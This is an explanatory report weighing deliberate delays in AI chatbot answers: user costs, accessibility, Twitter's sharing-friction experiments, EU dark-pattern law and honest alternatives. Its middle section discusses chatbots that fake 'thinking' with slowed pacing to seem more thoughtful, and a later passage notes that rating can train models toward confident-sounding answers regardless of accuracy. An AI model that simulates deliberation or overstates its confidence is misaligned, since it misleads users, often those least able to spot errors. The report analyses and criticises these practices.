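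Two further problems could make a pause less useful than calculated. Catching an error helps only if the user then finds a better answer, which takes more time and some knowledge. People may also start to ignore a fixed pause once the novelty fades. *Can't Stop* (2026) raises this risk about obstacles to endless scrolling through short videos. If the share of errors caught falls from 10% to 5%, the threshold at 95% accuracy doubles to about $44.

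### Who bears the cost of waiting

People may mind waits less than designers fear. Groups that used Tan and colleagues' chatbot reported average frustration of between 10.3 and 16.9 on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds. Only 7% of those who noticed a delay described it as frustrating, worrying or disruptive. However, participants were paid and had no deadline, and Tan and colleagues think they may have been more patient than people at work. In spoken conversation, a 6.5-second wait was enough to make virtual characters unpopular.

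Even mild dislike of delays matters if users can switch to a competitor. Tan and colleagues cite research on web search in which people preferred to click on whichever page loaded faster, even when the content was identical. A company that delays its chatbot's answers by ten seconds might lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and those customers would be no safer. Pacing is more practical where an institution such as a hospital chooses the software, or where a rule requires every company to do it.

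If a service answered 100 million questions a day, delaying each answer by ten seconds would take up about 278,000 hours of people's time daily. That time would be worth $10 million at the rate assumed above.

A deliberate pause could cause harm in an emergency. Someone who asks how to stop heavy bleeding needs the first instruction immediately. Tan and colleagues warn that even small artificial waits could be risky in healthcare, finance and safety. A system could try to recognize urgent questions from their wording, but it would sometimes fail. A button or spoken command that skips the pause is safer because the user knows how urgent the question is, although people in no hurry will use it too.

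Adding a delay could slow down people who depend on voice more than others. If a blind person asks the assistant four more questions to check part of an answer, a ten-second wait before every reply adds 40 seconds, while someone who can look back at the text loses no time. A silent pause may also sound like a fault to someone who can't see a loading icon. For someone who can't use their hands, voice may be the only way to turn off an alarm or unlock a door. None of the trials of added waits seems to have looked at these users separately. Until one does, it would be sensible to announce a pause with a short sound or phrase, let people skip it by voice, and never apply it to requests to repeat or explain something.

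### What happened when Twitter added friction

Few companies have published results from slowing down AI answers, but Twitter (now X) tried several ways to make people think before sharing posts. In June 2020, it began asking some Android users whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it (Fortune, 2020). TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* reports Twitter's finding that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. The number of people who opened an article before sharing it rose by 33%, and some then decided not to share it.

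This result measures actual checking, which most studies of AI do not. But both figures are relative. If 30 in 100 people had opened the article before, a 33% rise would bring the number to 40, and most would still share it without opening it. People can also open an article without reading it. Still, the prompt appeared only when someone was about to skip a specific check, and it made that check easy. A chatbot could ask users whether they want to open a source before they copy its citation.

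A broader prompt worked less well. In October 2020, before the US presidential election, Twitter began encouraging people to add a comment whenever they shared a post. Twitter (2020) reported that shares without a comment fell by 23%, shares with one rose by 26%, and sharing overall fell by 20%. However, 45% of the additional comments were a single word, and 70% were shorter than 25 characters. Twitter dropped the prompt in December because it didn't seem to add the context the company had hoped for.

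The prompt also did not reduce the sharing of unreliable news in particular. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) studied over 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that shares fell by more than 15% on average. The drop was no larger, and if anything smaller, for outlets with a poor record for accuracy. Shares fell by about 20% for left-wing outlets but only 5% for right-wing ones, apparently because conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. Twitter changed the button for everyone just before an election, so Ershov and Morales couldn't compare randomly assigned groups. But they found a similar split in an apolitical setting, among tweets by college football teams from Republican and Democratic counties.

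In the terms used for AI advice, the prompt reduced reliance without improving discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A pause can also affect groups of users differently, so it may do nothing for some of them even when the average shows an effect.

*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment that tested several kinds of friction with 3,501 American Twitter users during the 2022 midterm campaign. Each person saw two true and two false political tweets and could share one of them. With no extra step, 28% shared a false tweet and 30% shared a true one. The table shows how each step changed those rates, in percentage points.

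| Step before sharing | False tweets | True tweets |
|---|---|---|
| One extra click | −3.6 | No effect |
| Short warning that false news is common | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| Link to a fact-check of the false tweets | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| Rating the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets | −14.1 | No effect |

The extra click, the closest to a bare delay, had the smallest effect on the sharing of false tweets. The warning, which people could read in seconds, most improved the balance between true and false tweets shared. Rating four tweets presumably took much longer, but reduced false sharing only slightly more than the warning did. This suggests that designers should think more about what people learn from a pause than about how long it lasts.

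*Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment in which each additional click substantially reduced sharing of a far-right party's false statements among French Facebook users. The experiment included only false statements, so it couldn't show whether the clicks would also have reduced sharing of true ones.

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI. Guriev and colleagues estimate that the steps worked mostly by adding effort and by making people think more about their reputation, since sharing a falsehood can be embarrassing, and very little by changing what people believed about the tweets. Someone who asks a chatbot a private question has no audience, so a warning may have less effect. It might have more effect on a lawyer about to file a brief or an employee about to send a report.

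### Delays that look like thought

In a study by Tan and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot as more thoughtful after longer waits, although the same model wrote all the answers. A company could therefore improve its chatbot's ratings by slowing it down, without making it more accurate or its users more careful. Tan and colleagues warn that people who know little about a subject may be more likely than experts to overtrust slow answers. If so, slowing the chatbot down would mislead the people least able to spot a mistake. Tan and colleagues also cite Shi's work on deceptive design in chatbots, which includes "performative deliberation", the use of slowed pacing and hesitation to simulate mental effort.

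The technology writer Mike Elgan objects to deliberate pacing. In *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”* (2026), he accuses the researchers of recommending that developers trick users into believing a chatbot is considering their question. He compares this to background-check websites that show long, fabricated progress bars so that people will pay for a report they thought was free. He considers the chatbot version worse because many people already believe that AI has thoughts and feelings. Elgan argues that researchers who discover such a mistaken belief should correct it, and that AI should answer as fast as possible because it is a tool.

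The accusation is partly fair. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow down their answers, because fast ones seemed less thoughtful and useful. Elgan is right to object to this, since it would improve the product's image without protecting anyone. But Tan and colleagues also say that when designers use timing to influence how people interpret an answer, explaining this to users or giving them control helps preserve their agency.

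Elgan's conclusion doesn't follow. Tools often have safety features that slow people down. Some paper cutters, for example, work only when the operator presses two buttons at once. A pause can likewise give users time to think without implying anything about what the machine is doing. Elgan also suggests that random delays might teach people that AI doesn't think as they do. But with reasoning models, a longer wait often means more computation and a better answer, so random delays would hide a useful clue.

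Some researchers think deception in design can be acceptable. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar et al., 2013) defines benevolent deception as deception intended to benefit the user as well as the developer. It analyzes such cases by motive, means and opportunity, a model borrowed from criminology. Tan and colleagues apply this model to artificial delays. The motive may be to reduce mistakes, the means is control over what the user sees, and the opportunity arises because users can't tell how long the computer really needed.

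Tan and colleagues add that whether such a deception is acceptable depends partly on whether a truthful alternative exists and how the deception affects long-term trust. Both points count against disguised pauses, because a truthful label takes almost no effort to add, and users who discover that some waits are fake may stop trusting the real ones.

A deliberate pause is more defensible if it would still work when the screen explained its purpose. An instruction such as "Take ten seconds to work out your own answer" should help at least as much as an unexplained wait, because it tells people what to do. A delay that works only by making the machine seem thoughtful would lose its effect once people knew it had been added on purpose.

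Researchers still need to test a pause with an honest label. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait came with a message about processing, although their simulated AI had nothing to process. An honest label might work better or worse than that message, so the result doesn't fully support the kind of pause a designer should use.

### Is it paternalistic to make adults wait?

A compulsory pause overrides people's own judgment about how carefully to read. It also makes an expert who has already checked the answer wait as long as a novice who hasn't.

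The objection that deliberate pacing is paternalistic is strongest when a private user asks a question that affects nobody else. It is weaker when the user's mistake would harm someone else, such as a doctor's patient or a lawyer's client, because protecting that person's interest in careful work isn't paternalism.

Designers choose a speed anyway, so an instant answer isn't neutral, as defenders of pacing might point out. But this does little to justify a delay. Most users would presumably choose the instant answer, and a designer who chooses otherwise still owes them a reason.

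A better reply is to let people decide in advance when they want a pause. *Citizens Versus the Internet* describes self-nudging, in which people change their own digital surroundings to suit their goals, for example by turning off notifications or moving distracting apps off the home screen. A chatbot user could similarly ask for a pause on medical and financial questions only. Giving people a choice doesn't always make a measure less effective. Henry and colleagues found that fact-checks reduced the sharing of false statements by about 45%, whether people had to see them or could choose to.

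However, people tend to loosen voluntary limits over time. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, analyzed records from over 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool that puts obstacles between people and websites they want to use less. Users typically began with demanding obstacles and chose easier ones over time. Yet many kept asking the program to let them choose again on their next visit instead of saving the easy setting.

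Kovacs and colleagues take this as a sign that people expected to return to the harder obstacles soon. Some users may have learned which level suited them, but others apparently wanted a limit in general, though not at that moment. A chatbot could respect both wishes by letting users skip any single pause immediately but delaying any change to the setting until the next day.

### European rules on manipulative design

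EU law could affect disguised delays more than open ones. The AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But the ban would rarely cover a few seconds of fake thinking, because that would seldom cause significant harm.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, might set a lower bar. It would ban "dark patterns" in online services. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes these as design tricks, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out, that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. Companies could face fines of up to 6% of global turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions,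 as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes, so the text may change.

By that description, a fake progress bar that leads someone to buy a report looks like a dark pattern. A shopping assistant that pretends to compare offers before recommending its owner's product might be one too. A labeled pause that makes a user reconsider a payment seems nearly the opposite, because it gives them a chance to back out. A free chatbot that waits a few seconds to seem thoughtful is harder to classify, since it may not push anyone into a decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposed Act would protect consumers well when they deal with AI agents.

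### Honest alternatives to a general delay

Most alternatives take far less time than delaying every answer. The table again uses the rate of one cent a second. The share for irreversible actions is Anthropic's estimate for agents running on its models, and the share for opened sources is based on Google users clicking a link in roughly 1% of AI summaries. The other shares and all the times are assumptions.

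| Measure | Time each use takes | How often it applies | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on every answer | 10 seconds | 100% of answers | 10 cents |
| Labeled pause on high-stakes answers | 10 seconds | 10% of answers | 1 cent |
| First guess on high-stakes answers | 20 seconds | 10% of answers | 2 cents |
| Approval before an irreversible action | 2 minutes | 0.8% of actions | 1 cent |
| Spoken statement of doubt | 2 seconds | 10% of answers | 0.2 cents |
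| Written copy with sources | 30 seconds | Opened for 1% of answers | 0.3 cents |

The two measures also help in different situations. A labeled pause suits decisions where the user already has the relevant facts, such as a payment's amount and recipient. Asking for a first guess suits students and professionals who know the subject, but makes little sense for someone who wants a train time and has no idea what it might be.

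Pausing an AI agent at a well-chosen point so the user can check its work can even save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people using AI agents, and seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model to choose when the agent should stop for the user to check its work. Each stop takes some of the user's time, even when the work is right. If it is wrong, the user has to look back through every step since the last stop to find and correct the first error. The agent then redoes everything from there, so errors take longer to fix when stops are further apart. The model works backward from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

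The best schedule for stops depends heavily on the agent's reliability. If each step is right 90% of the time, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 35%. At 99% per step, the chance is 90%, so the agent can go much longer between stops.

In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, the scheduled stops cut the time to complete tasks by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of people preferred them. The tasks had clear right and wrong results, and Zhou and colleagues assumed in their model that people notice an error when they stop to look. That assumption is optimistic, because people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials in the earlier observations, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Zhou and colleagues also minimized time instead of harm, so a designer would still need to add a stop before any step the user can't undo.

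Instead of pausing for ten seconds, a voice assistant can say "I'm not sure about the dose" in about two, and the listener then knows what to check. But Ibrahim and colleagues report that researchers still can't measure a language model's uncertainty reliably, so the assistant may not give the warning when it is needed. Training can make this worse, because the people who rate answers often prefer confident-sounding ones, whether or not they are correct.

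An assistant could also answer aloud at once, then send a written copy with sources to the user's phone. A driver could check it after parking, and a blind user could go through it with a screen reader at their own speed. Few people would open most of these copies, but ignoring one would take no time. The copy would come too late for decisions people make immediately, so an assistant should still stop and ask before it sends money or changes a prescription.
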